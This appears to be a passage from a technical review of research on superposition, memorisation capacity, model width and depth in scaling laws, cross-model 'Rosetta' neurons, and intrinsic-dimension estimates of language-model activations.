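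Trained networks can also share neurons less tidily. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with 1,000 neurons to detect all 4,950 pairs of 100 on-off inputs, with three inputs active at a time. Every neuron responded to every input, with one of only two weights, typically around 0.1 and −0.25. For any pair of inputs, there are therefore four kinds of neuron: one with the positive weight on both inputs, one with the negative weight on both, and two with one of each. Adding the responses of the first two kinds, subtracting those of the two mixed kinds, and multiplying by 4 gives exactly 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise, if the bias is 0.05. The third active input adds noise, which averages out over many neurons.

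Newgas's network used this circuit even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own. Extra neurons made the answers more accurate but did not make individual neurons easier to interpret. If the size hypothesis is that a large enough layer will have one neuron per feature, this result counts against it, though a linear readout can still separate the pairs.

### How much a parameter stores

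The number of parameters also limits how much information a model can store about its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this with invented biographies. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, trained language models on text stating these facts, and calculated how many bits the models must contain to reproduce the facts as accurately as they did. Models of many shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures.

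At 2 bits per parameter, a model the size of Pythia-410M could hold about 811 million bits. One biography contains about 51 bits, including the choice of name, so the model could hold the biographies of about 16 million people.

*How much do language models memorize?* used sequences of random tokens, which leave nothing to learn except the sequences. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. One had 8 layers of width 256, 6.86 million parameters and a measured capacity of 25.1 million bits. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained $64\times11=704$ bits. About 36,000 distinct sequences therefore fill the model, which relates the number of training examples, $T$, to the parameter count.

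The models' capacity to memorize training examples followed their parameter count more closely than their width. A model with 8 layers of width 128 stored 3.49 bits per parameter, and one with 2 layers of width 256, which had slightly more parameters in total, stored 3.66. Adding layers can therefore increase capacity. Doubling the width at a fixed depth increases it even more, since it roughly quadruples the data needed to fill the model.

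The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on the task. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small transformers that memorised random labels stored only about 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two larger estimates as a range of 2 to 4 bits, but those estimates don't quite measure the same thing, because Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts and the other experiment counted exact sequences. Doubling numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li compressed the parameters of trained models to 8 bits each without losing capacity, but at 4 bits each, capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter.

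Even by the highest estimate, language models are far too small to store their training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Pythia-410M could hold 1.46 billion bits. The 800-million-parameter model in Hernandez and colleagues' repeated-data experiments typically had a loss of 2.0 per token, or 2.9 bits. At that rate, about 500 million tokens would fill Pythia-410M, but its training run processed roughly 300 billion. Most of what it learns must therefore be shared between passages, although it can still memorise some of them.

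More parameters can add knowledge without adding much interference, as long as most of that knowledge stays out of the activation vector on any one input. For example, a fact about a person's employer always takes up space in the weights, but it needs to enter the vector only when the text concerns that person.

### Experts that stay idle

Mixture-of-experts models replace a feed-forward layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Most parameters are therefore unused for any one token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, but its storage capacity was lower by a factor of only 1.3 compared with an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters.

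In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested whether experts also reduce interference. They gave each expert its own copy of the toy model of superposition. In one comparison, an ordinary model compressed 20 features into 6 dimensions, while a second model had three experts with 2 dimensions each and used one expert at a time. The ordinary model represented 10 features and the model with experts represented 8. Any two features could interfere in the ordinary model, but features in different experts could not.

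In larger comparisons with 100 features and 20 dimensions in total, the ordinary model represented more features per dimension than the mixture-of-experts models, and its reconstruction loss was consistently lower, by about 0.03 to 0.08. This difference in loss narrowed as the number of experts increased. Less superposition therefore came with higher loss, although Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models may become more interpretable without sacrificing performance.

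Their finding that superposition keeps falling as experts are added is less secure. The models with 4, 10 and 20 experts used one, two and five at a time, respectively, and the measure of features per dimension divides by the number in use. If the router's weights for the active experts add up to 1, this division alone lowers the result. The toy model also gives experts an advantage they would lack in a transformer, because each has its own vectors. Experts in a language model read from and write to the same residual stream, which does not widen as experts are added. They may therefore separate the computation but leave the features in the stream just as crowded.

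### Transformers with most weights missing

Another way to add width without adding connections is to force most weights to zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers this way on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also limited activations so that about one in four was non-zero.

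For 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, the researchers deleted as many parts of each model as they could while keeping the loss on the task below a target. To delete a part, they fixed its activation at its average value. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks had 9 connections. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another recorded which type it was, and an attention head copied the type to the end of the string.

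The most relevant experiment changed the width while holding the number of non-zero weights fixed. Wider models had lower loss and smaller circuits. Each neuron in a wider model has fewer connections, since the same number of non-zero weights is spread over more neurons. Yet the model can express more, because the positions of those weights also carry information. If one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, its position carries about 11 bits, and doubling the width adds 2 more.

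This is some of the best evidence for the size hypothesis, because the width grew without adding working parameters. But the sparse weights forced these models to use the extra width for separate, lightly connected neurons, and Newgas's network suggests that ordinary training may not. Circuit size is also only a proxy for understanding. Gao and colleagues examined by hand three circuits chosen because they looked simple, and found that some but not all of the circuits' parts had a single meaning across the whole training distribution.

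The later paper *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models such as Pythia-70M.

Making the weights sparse considerably reduces a model's capability. At a fixed total size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues call the models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping the circuits interpretable. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with linear maps that translate activations between the two, but their results with this method are preliminary.

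## What changes inside trained models as they grow

Language models trained without forcing their weights to be sparse predict text better as they grow, but this alone is weak evidence that their features become easier to tell apart. A larger model may have lower loss because it represents features that a smaller one leaves out, because its features interfere less, or because it computes their values more accurately. Even features that interfere less can still be spread over many neurons, which leaves single neurons as hard to interpret as before.

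### Two reasons for loss to fall with width

Loss falls roughly as a power law in model size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) asked whether superposition could be the reason. They trained the toy model of superposition on features with uneven frequencies. In most of their experiments, the $i$-th most frequent feature was active on a share of inputs proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, and each input had one active feature on average.

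They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. Ordinary weight decay favours frequent features, because a direction keeps its length only if its feature lowers the loss enough to offset the decay. With strong decay, the model represents about as many features as it has dimensions, which they call weak superposition. To get what they call strong superposition, where the model represents nearly all $n$ features, they replaced the decay with a term that pulls every direction toward length 1.

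Weight decay is probably the main reason features go missing from these models. Their widths ranged from 10 to 100, all above the critical width of about 7 that Guo and colleagues' formula gives for 1,000 equally frequent features with one active at a time. Uneven frequencies would raise the critical width. In Prieto and colleagues' experiment with real words, weight decay strengthened the overlap between related words, so it doesn't reduce overlap in general.

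In the weak regime, the loss comes from dropped features. Active values have a mean square of 4/3, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments, so a dropped feature costs 4/3 times its frequency $p_i$. If the model keeps the $m$ most frequent features and $\alpha$ is above 1, the loss is

$$\frac43\sum_{i>m}p_i\;\propto\;\int_m^n i^{-\alpha}\,di\;\propto\;m^{-(\alpha-1)}$$

as long as $n$ is much larger than $m$. The loss is a power law only because the frequencies are. When Liu, Liu and Gore made the frequencies fall exponentially instead, the power law disappeared.

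In the strong regime no feature is missing, so the loss comes from overlap between feature directions. The squared overlap is about $1/m$, so the loss also falls as $1/m$. This held whether feature frequencies fell exponentially, linearly or as a moderate power law.

The exception is when feature frequencies follow a steep power law. Directions can attain the Welch bound only if they all overlap equally, and at width $m$ at most $m(m+1)/2$ directions can do this. In the trained models, roughly the $m^2/2$ most frequent features had directions longer than 1, with squared overlaps close to the bound. Rarer features had shorter directions and larger overlaps, which in the worst case don't shrink with width. The total frequency of these rarer features is proportional to $(m^2/2)^{-(\alpha-1)}$, so their contribution falls as $m^{-2(\alpha-1)}$. The measured exponent was close to the larger of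 1 and $2(\alpha-1)$.

| Frequency exponent $\alpha$ | Loss exponent, weak superposition | Loss exponent, strong superposition | Loss left after doubling the width, weak | Loss left after doubling the width, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 87% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 71% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 25% |

The rule for the strong regime comes from observation, and nobody has derived it. It is slightly odd, because when two falling terms are added, the slower one normally dominates in the end, which would give the smaller exponent. Liu, Liu and Gore suggest that when frequencies fall steeply, training first removes the interference among the most frequent features, so the rare ones account for most of what remains. They say they can't predict where the change happens.

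At a given width, the models with more superposition had lower loss. Liu, Liu and Gore therefore propose training language models in ways that encourage superposition, since making features overlap more could let smaller models match larger ones.

### Tokens as features

Testing the theory on language models requires a list of their features, which nobody has. Liu, Liu and Gore used tokens as a substitute, treating each row of the language model head, the embedding table that produces the predictions, as a feature direction. The head has one row per token, so $n$ is the vocabulary size.

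In four families of models (Meta's OPT, OpenAI's GPT-2, Alibaba's Qwen, and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the mean squared overlap between rows scaled to length 1 fell roughly as $1/m$. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent near 1, for which the toy model predicts a loss exponent of 1. The toy model uses squared error and language models use cross-entropy, but cross-entropy should also grow roughly in proportion to the mean squared overlap if the overlaps are small.

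They then fitted the measured losses with

$$\text{loss}=\frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}}+\text{a remainder}$$

where the remainder may differ between families and evaluation texts but not between model sizes. The exponent $\alpha_m$ came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. They also derived a value for Chinchilla, a series of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling. Its loss falls as the parameter count to the power −0.35, and its parameter count grows as the width to the power 2.52, which together give 0.88 ± 0.06.

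The good agreement supports an interpretation of the output layer, but it doesn't show why loss falls in the whole network. Shi and colleagues object that the analysis covers only the language model head, with tokens standing in for features, and measures no intermediate layer. Earlier layers also have features such as the text being in French, and there may be far more of these than tokens. Tokens are an easy case because even at width 512, the toy model's limit of $m^2/2$ is about 131,000, more than twice Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000.

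The measured overlaps show that the rows don't bunch together, but they don't show that training arranged them, because random directions also have a mean squared overlap of $1/m$. Smaller overlaps reduce the interference $\sqrt{k/m}$ only if the number of active features $k$ grows more slowly than the width $m$. From width 1,024 to 8,192, the typical overlap falls from 0.031 to 0.011, but the interference would stay the same if $k$ also grew eightfold.

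Liu, Liu and Gore themselves point out that the models in these families also get deeper as they get wider. If depth doubles whenever width does, a loss that falls as one over depth looks exactly like one that falls as one over width.

### Separating width from depth

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) gives width and depth separate terms in a formula for loss. Fitting the formula to about 200 losses reconstructed from the Chinchilla models gave a width exponent of 0.98 ± 0.08 and a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. So width $m$ seems to have its own effect, close to $1/m$. However, the formula has seven free parameters and was not derived from first principles.

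The depth result has a different explanation from the width result. In Pythia-410M, each middle layer turns the activation vector by a similar small angle, roughly 26°, for 99.6% of tokens. Most of the inspected exceptions were the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, the turn per layer is smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, and the directions of successive turns are only weakly related. Many layers therefore seem to make noisy estimates of the same update, rather than each adding a new level of abstraction. The average of $L$ independent estimates has an error of order $1/\sqrt L$, and near its minimum the loss grows with the square of the error, so the loss falls as $1/L$.

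The alternative was that layers trace a smooth path in ever finer steps. In small residual networks trained to imitate deeper ones, loss after full training fell with depth $L$ as $1/L^3$ when the target had a smooth path, and as $1/L$ when it didn't. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues can't exclude other mechanisms with the same exponent. They also allow that groups of layers may have different functions. When Pythia-12B completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", one group appears to retrieve information about the Space Needle, and a later group extracts "Seattle". *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that the averaging account doesn't explain why layers behave alike, and looks for the cause in the nonlinearity of attention.

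If added layers mostly repeat the same estimates, a deeper model's loss would fall because the model computes feature values more accurately, and its activation vectors would not need to represent more features. This is a guess, because the measurements cover whole activation vectors rather than individual features.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper, combine these results into one formula:

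$$\text{loss}=\frac{c_\tau}{\tau^{1/3}}+\frac{c_m}{m}+\frac{c_L}{L}+\text{a constant}$$

Here $\tau$ is training time, weighted by the learning rate, and the constant is the unpredictability of the text itself. They argue that the exponents are fixed by general properties of transformers, while the data and the details of the architecture affect the coefficients. The formula also implies a best shape. A model has about $12Lm^2$ parameters outside its embeddings, and for a fixed parameter count the sum of the width and depth terms is smallest when

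$$\frac{c_m}{m}=2\,\frac{c_L}{L}$$

Width and depth should therefore grow in proportion. For Chinchilla the fitted ratio is about 64 dimensions per layer, but any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss (the part above the constant) by less than 5%. This would explain why earlier work found that shape hardly matters.

When computing power is split optimally between model size and data, incomplete training accounts for half of the reducible loss (the part a larger, longer-trained model could remove), limited width for a third and limited depth for a sixth. So even if interference causes all the loss from limited width, removing it would eliminate only a third of the reducible loss.

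The evidence for separate width and depth terms is weaker than the evidence for the formula as a whole. Liu and Gore could use only six Pythia models to study width and depth, and they call that part less conclusive. The formula fits a third model family, Farseer, well, but width is exactly proportional to depth in those models, so their data cannot separate the two effects.

The older and more common view is that the exponents come from power laws in the data, because models learn frequent features or skills first. This is essentially the weak regime of the toy model, in which a wider layer adds missing features. In the strong regime, a wider layer makes the features the model already has easier to tell apart. The size hypothesis therefore depends heavily on which regime language models are in. Liu and Gore suggest that both views may be right at different stages. Language statistics predict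 an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for the effect of dataset size, which fits early training, but later training follows an exponent closer to one third.

### Model shape and training speed

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained models of 152 shapes at twelve parameter budgets, from 0.3 million to 50 million. The best depth grew with parameter count $P$ as $P^{0.46}$ and the best width as about $P^{0.27}$, while Liu and Gore's formula gives $P^{1/3}$ for both. This difference doesn't clearly contradict the formula, because the models read text byte by byte, were all trained with a single recipe and were far smaller than most of the Chinchilla models.

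Sun, Yang and colleagues also looked for an effect of superposition on the network's overall behaviour. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, an entry of $J^{\mathsf T}J$ is large when its two inputs push the outputs strongly in the same direction. They averaged $J^{\mathsf T}J$ over many texts and took the square root of the sum of its squared entries. At every budget of 10 million parameters or more, the shapes with lower loss had smaller values, with a correlation of at least 0.95. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the relation disappeared.

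The measure combines the strength of responses with their overlap, so it isn't a count of features. A toy experiment in the same paper shows how it can mislead. The experiment repeated the width-2 double descent test with 1,000 features, and the test loss and the measure both peaked at 500 training examples and then fell. But at 40,000 examples, the network's loss was 0.9932, slightly higher than the 0.9924 of a predictor that ignored its input and always returned the average training example. The network's responses overlapped less, but it had not learned anything useful about individual features.

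Superposition may also affect the order in which a model learns its features. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a student network to multiply each of 1,024 features by a given importance. With a dimension for every feature, the network learned frequent features first. If frequencies fall as $i^{-a}$ and importances as $i^{-b}$, the loss then falls with training time as a power law with exponent

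$$\frac{a+2b-1}{a}$$

which is only 0.09 at $a=1.1$ and $b=0$. When they squeezed the same features into 128 to 512 dimensions along random directions, the exponent rose to about 1 whatever the frequencies and importances. The random directions mix the features, so each training step improves many of them at once.

The comparison changes more than width, because only the narrow networks had a bias and a ReLU. Chen, Chen and colleagues stress that the exponent of 1 does not appear without them. That exponent also describes only the middle of training, after which the narrow networks level off at a loss set by their width. Liu and Gore fit a smaller exponent, one third, to language models. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has established a comparable speed-up in trained language models.

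### How much of the width carries variance

Extra width might also go largely unused. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, examined the feed-forward neurons of LLaMA, GPT-2 and nGPT models. They split the variance of the activations into perpendicular directions and asked how many of these directions matter. If direction $i$ carries a share $q_i$ of the variance, two common answers are

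$$\text{hard rank}=\frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2},\qquad \text{soft rank}=e^{-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i}$$

The hard rank and the soft rank both equal the number of directions if the variance is spread evenly, but the hard rank depends mostly on the largest shares. Suppose one direction carries half of the variance and the other half is spread evenly over 1,000 other directions. The hard rank is 4 and the soft rank is 63. If that other half is spread over 2,000 directions instead, the soft rank rises to 89 and the hard rank stays at 4.

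Real models show a similar split. Soft rank followed an almost perfect power law in feed-forward width, while hard rank grew less than proportionally and varied a lot. At larger widths, more of the variance fell within a narrow subspace. Jha and Reagen conclude that the models under-use much of the space.

That conclusion is too strong if the goal is to tell features apart. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 adds very little variance even if it has its own direction, while a dense feature can add a lot, so the low-variance directions may be where the rare features are. Like intrinsic dimension, these ranks describe the whole cloud of activations and can't be used to count features. The measurements also cover only the feed-forward neurons, so they don't show whether the residual stream has spare room.

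### Neurons that reappear in other models

A more direct approach is to look for neurons that several independently trained models share. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) call these Rosetta neurons. To find them, they ran two language models on the same set of about 10 million tokens and correlated the activations of every feed-forward neuron in one model with those of every feed-forward neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a pair if each correlated best with the other. They found hardly any pairs in untrained networks.

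Comparisons of similarly sized models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families found that larger models had more Rosetta neurons, which are neurons that respond similarly to the same inputs in different models. Their number grew only as the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7, so they made up a smaller share of larger models. The models ranged from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million. At a power of 0.6, that fiftyfold increase gives about ten times as many Rosetta neurons and reduces their share to roughly a fifth of what it was. Vision models with up to 5 billion parameters gave exponents in the same range.

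The Rosetta neurons also became more selective in larger models. Each neuron adds a direction to the residual stream, and Dravid and colleagues measured how well this direction aligns with each token's output direction. The alignments have high kurtosis when a neuron promotes only a few tokens. In Pythia, average kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near that of a normal distribution for other neurons. The texts that most activated Rosetta neurons also shifted toward code and mathematics, although all Pythia models were trained on the same data.

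A single Rosetta neuron in Pythia-6.9B, meaning one with a match in another model, could pick out JavaScript functions from a collection of code in several languages almost perfectly. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) was 0.98. A neuron that also responded to JavaScript but had no such match scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random selection. This example is hand-picked, but it shows how selective a neuron in a fairly large model can be.

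Dravid and colleagues explain the trend as a division of a limited budget. They rank features by importance and assume that the importance of feature $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1. Each feature has an isolation score $s_r$, the ratio of its own signal to everything else in the neuron where it is clearest. A network with $N$ neurons then maximises

$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\ln(1+s_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_r s_r\le\kappa N$$

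where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a very mixed feature helps more than polishing one that is already clean. At the optimum, a little extra isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any, so $r^{-\beta}/(1+s_r)$ is equal for all of them. This gives

$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1$$

up to a cutoff rank $r_0$, and zero beyond it. The scores add up to an amount proportional to $r_0^{\beta}$, which has to match the budget, so $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. The measured powers of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

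For $\beta=2$, quadrupling the number of neurons doubles the number of features with any isolation and quadruples $1+s_r$ for every feature that was already inside the cutoff. The most important features become better isolated, while the long tail of less important ones stays mixed.

That tail persists in the model because Dravid and colleagues assume that a network represents more features than it has neurons, and that the number of features grows at least in proportion to the number of neurons. If the number of features were fixed, the cutoff would eventually pass the last one and a large enough network would isolate them all, as the size hypothesis predicts. So the model shows how unending crowding could produce the observed pattern, but it can't establish that crowding continues at every size.

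### Whether larger models are easier to interpret

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports a large experiment in which people used the two most common methods for interpreting units on nine vision networks. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to interpret, and the newest models appeared even less interpretable than older ones. The networks differed in more than size, and the results predate today's largest vision models.

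Dravid and colleagues ran a newer, automated test on OpenCLIP, a family of vision models trained on images with captions. For each neuron, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the twenty images that activated the neuron most, with maps of where it responded, and asked whether the images shared a single visual feature. As model size increased, the proportion that passed rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others.

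This may explain why the human experiment found no benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a small model's neurons are Rosetta neurons and 50% of these are interpretable, compared with 20% of the rest. Overall, 23% of its neurons are interpretable. In a larger model, suppose only 5% are Rosetta neurons and 70% of these are interpretable, compared with 15% of the rest. The overall figure falls to about 18%. A researcher who samples neurons at random would find the larger model harder to interpret, even though it would be easier for someone who knew to look at the Rosetta neurons.

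Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues that found coherent patterns in the top examples for random directions about as often as for trained neurons. This weakens any claim based on the pass rates about how many neurons have a single meaning. It is less of a problem for the comparison between Rosetta neurons and the others, because the same judge assessed both groups in the same way.

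Both tests examine individual units, so they can miss features that have become easier to separate but don't line up with any neuron. Loss, conversely, can fall while features stay as mixed as before, as it does below the critical width in Guo and colleagues' toy model. Testing whether extra width reduces interference in a real model would require following the same features across widths, for instance by distilling one model into several narrower ones.

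## Measuring the intrinsic dimension of representations

Researchers can study the shape of a model's activations without knowing any of its features, using only the distances between sampled activation vectors. They usually summarize that shape by its intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud of vectors locally. Published estimates for language models are very low, often about 20 in layers of width 2,048. At face value, these estimates suggest that models use only a tiny part of their width. If so, a shortage of width could hardly be what keeps their features mixed.

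### From neighbour distances to a dimension

The standard estimators rely on how quickly the number of points grows with distance. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of other points within it on a curve, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by $2^d$ in $d$ dimensions. The two-nearest-neighbour method (TwoNN) needs only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

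The method assumes that the points have roughly constant density out to distance $r_2$. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The ratio $r_2/r_1$ exceeds a given value $\mu$ if this neighbour lies in the smaller ball of radius $r_2/\mu$, which takes up a share $\mu^{-d}$ of the volume. The probability that the ratio is at most $\mu$ is therefore

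$$1-\mu^{-d}$$

whatever the density. It follows that $\ln\mu$ has an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. To estimate $d$, one averages $\ln\mu$ over all $N$ points and inverts the result:

$$\hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_i \ln\mu_i}$$

Suppose five points have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.40 and 2.00. The logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.182, 0.336 and 0.693, which add up to 1.356, so the estimated dimension is 5/1.356, or about 3.7. Without the last point it would be 6.0. With 1,800 independent points, the random error shrinks to about 2%. But the ratios get closer together as the dimension rises, with the median falling from 1.41 in two dimensions to 1.035 in twenty.

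The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) uses more neighbours. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, give it for a point with neighbours at distances $r_1$ to $r_j$ as

$$\hat d(x)=\left[\frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{i=1}^{j-1}\ln\frac{r_j}{r_i}\right]^{-1}$$

With $j=2$ this is $1/\ln\mu$, so TwoNN is a special case, but the result depends on how one combines the points. The average of $1/\ln\mu$ over the five points above is 8.2, because the smallest ratio dominates. Averaging the logarithms before taking the reciprocal gives 3.7 again. A third method, GRIDE, compares more distant neighbours, such as the 64th with the 32nd.

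Linear measures can differ greatly from the intrinsic dimension. The participation ratio, which is the same as Jha and Reagen's hard rank, is the effective number of perpendicular directions that share the variance. A continuous ring of weekdays has a participation ratio of 2, because it spans a plane, but an intrinsic dimension of 1. If a layer represents 1,000 equally frequent features in perpendicular directions and only one is active at a time, the participation ratio is about 1,000, but the intrinsic dimension is still 1.

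### About twenty dimensions, or seven, or ninety

In the preprint *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension of every layer in six models. The table gives the highest value in each model, excluding the token embeddings, and the MLE value for the final layer.

| Model | Width | TwoNN peak | MLE peak | MLE, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
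| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

In all six models, the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension rises towards the middle layers and then falls towards the output. Within each family, the larger model is 2.1 to 2.7 times as wide, but its peak estimate is only 2% to 7% higher.

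Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, estimated intrinsic dimensions between 5 and 37 in 28 models with widths from 768 to 4,096. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and recorded the vector at the last token, where the model produces its answer. The rise and fall in dimension across layers was clear in what the feed-forward layers add to the residual stream, and smoother in the stream itself. When they converted each layer's vectors directly into predictions, the predictions in many models became accurate at or just after the peak in dimension. They interpret this as the model compressing its representation when it reaches an answer, but stress that it is only a correlation. The final layer's dimension predicted accuracy weakly at best, and that relationship disappeared when they left out models that did no better than the baseline.

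Estimates of intrinsic dimension depend heavily on which vectors are sampled, which makes the agreement between Mabrok's six models less reassuring. His estimate for GPT-2 small, in the first row of the table, peaks at 19. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), Sharma and Kaplan estimated more than 90 dimensions for the same model, using 10,000 vectors, each from the last token of a different text. When they used the 1,024 tokens of a single passage instead, the estimate was about 7. Mabrok recorded every token in a set of passages, about 1,800 vectors per layer, so his sample falls between the two. Tokens from one passage share most of their context, which probably gives each vector a few unusually close neighbours and lowers the estimate.

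### Many features in few local dimensions

An intrinsic dimension of 20 can be consistent with thousands of features in superposition, because intrinsic dimension is local and depends on the features active near a given vector, not on how many exist. Suppose $k$ features with continuous values are active on an input, and each has a single direction. Small changes in their values move the activation vector within a flat piece of at most $k$ dimensions. Inputs with other active features lie on other pieces. The whole cloud is a union of these pieces, each with at most $k$ dimensions no matter how many pieces there are.

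For example, there are about $4\times10^{61}$ ways to choose 20 active features out of 10,000, and each choice has its own piece with at most 20 dimensions. Yet the simple readout needs a width of about 2,300 to read all 10,000 features, according to Vompa's formula with the same tolerance of ½ and failure rate of 1% as before. That is close to the widths of the larger models in the table. Mabrok calls the ratio of intrinsic dimension to width "dimension utilisation" and finds values of 1% to 3%. The ratio would be about 1% in this example, but the other 99% of the width would still be useful because it keeps the overlaps between feature directions small.

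The bound needs adjusting for other kinds of feature. A feature that is either on or off adds nothing to the local dimension, because its value cannot change slightly. A feature whose values form a continuous circle adds one dimension, although the circle spans two. A dense feature with a continuous value adds one dimension almost everywhere, so a reliable estimate of 20 would at least limit how many independent features of this kind a layer can have.

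In practice the estimates are not reliable enough for that. To measure a piece, the estimator needs each point's neighbours to have the same active features as the point itself, and in a finite sample they rarely do. Suppose each of 10,000 vectors has a different single active feature, with perpendicular directions and values spread between 0 and 1. The true dimension is 1. But the nearest neighbours of almost every vector are the few vectors closest to zero, which are all nearly the same distance away. The ratios TwoNN uses are therefore extremely close to 1, and it returns a dimension in the thousands. An estimate can be far above $k$ as well as below it.

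### Which neighbours the sample contains

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, tested how the choice of sample affects estimates of intrinsic dimension in real models. They took 10,000 extracts from Wikipedia, cut each off at a noun, and recorded the vector at that noun, varying the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. They ran GRIDE on these vectors with neighbourhoods of $j=16$ to $j=512$ points.

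Vectors for the same noun cluster together, even in different contexts. If each noun has more than $j$ vectors in the sample, all the neighbours can come from the same noun. The estimate then describes how context changes the representation of one word, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime. If each noun has fewer vectors, the neighbourhood has to include other nouns, and the estimate describes how different words are arranged. They call this the global regime. The switch should begin when the number of nouns reaches

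$$\frac{N}{j}$$

which is about 78 for 10,000 vectors and neighbourhoods of 128. The estimates switched at the predicted point in all eight models, with no fitted parameters, and also with the MLE.

Differences in the number of distinct words can reverse a comparison between two groups. In Qwen3-8B, prepositions had a higher dimension than nouns when both groups had 25 words with 400 vectors each. In the unbalanced sample, nouns appeared to have the higher dimension. That sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions, which at $j=128$ puts the nouns in the global regime and the prepositions in the local one.

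The peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes, so it is more robust than any single estimate of the dimension. A second, sharper peak appeared in late layers, but only in samples near the switch, and Osman and colleagues explain it as an artefact. The clusters loosen towards the output, so neighbourhoods that contained only one noun in earlier layers start to include others.

### Estimates that rise when the dimension cannot

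Even the robust peak in estimated dimension may not be a peak in the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next if each layer is Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches distances by at most some fixed factor. Such a layer can spread out the points around a vector only by that factor, so the number of points within a small radius cannot fall off as a higher power of the radius than it did before the layer. Most network components are Lipschitz, yet estimates rise through the early layers of both image classifiers and language models. The estimates therefore do not track the true dimension, even allowing for a constant bias.

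The argument needs some care for language models, because researchers usually measure only the last token's vector. Attention adds information from earlier tokens, so this vector depends on more than the last token's vector in the layer below, and its dimension could in principle rise. Schulte and Rügamer's second argument covers this case. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many possible texts. The possible activation vectors in every layer therefore form a countable set, which has dimension zero.

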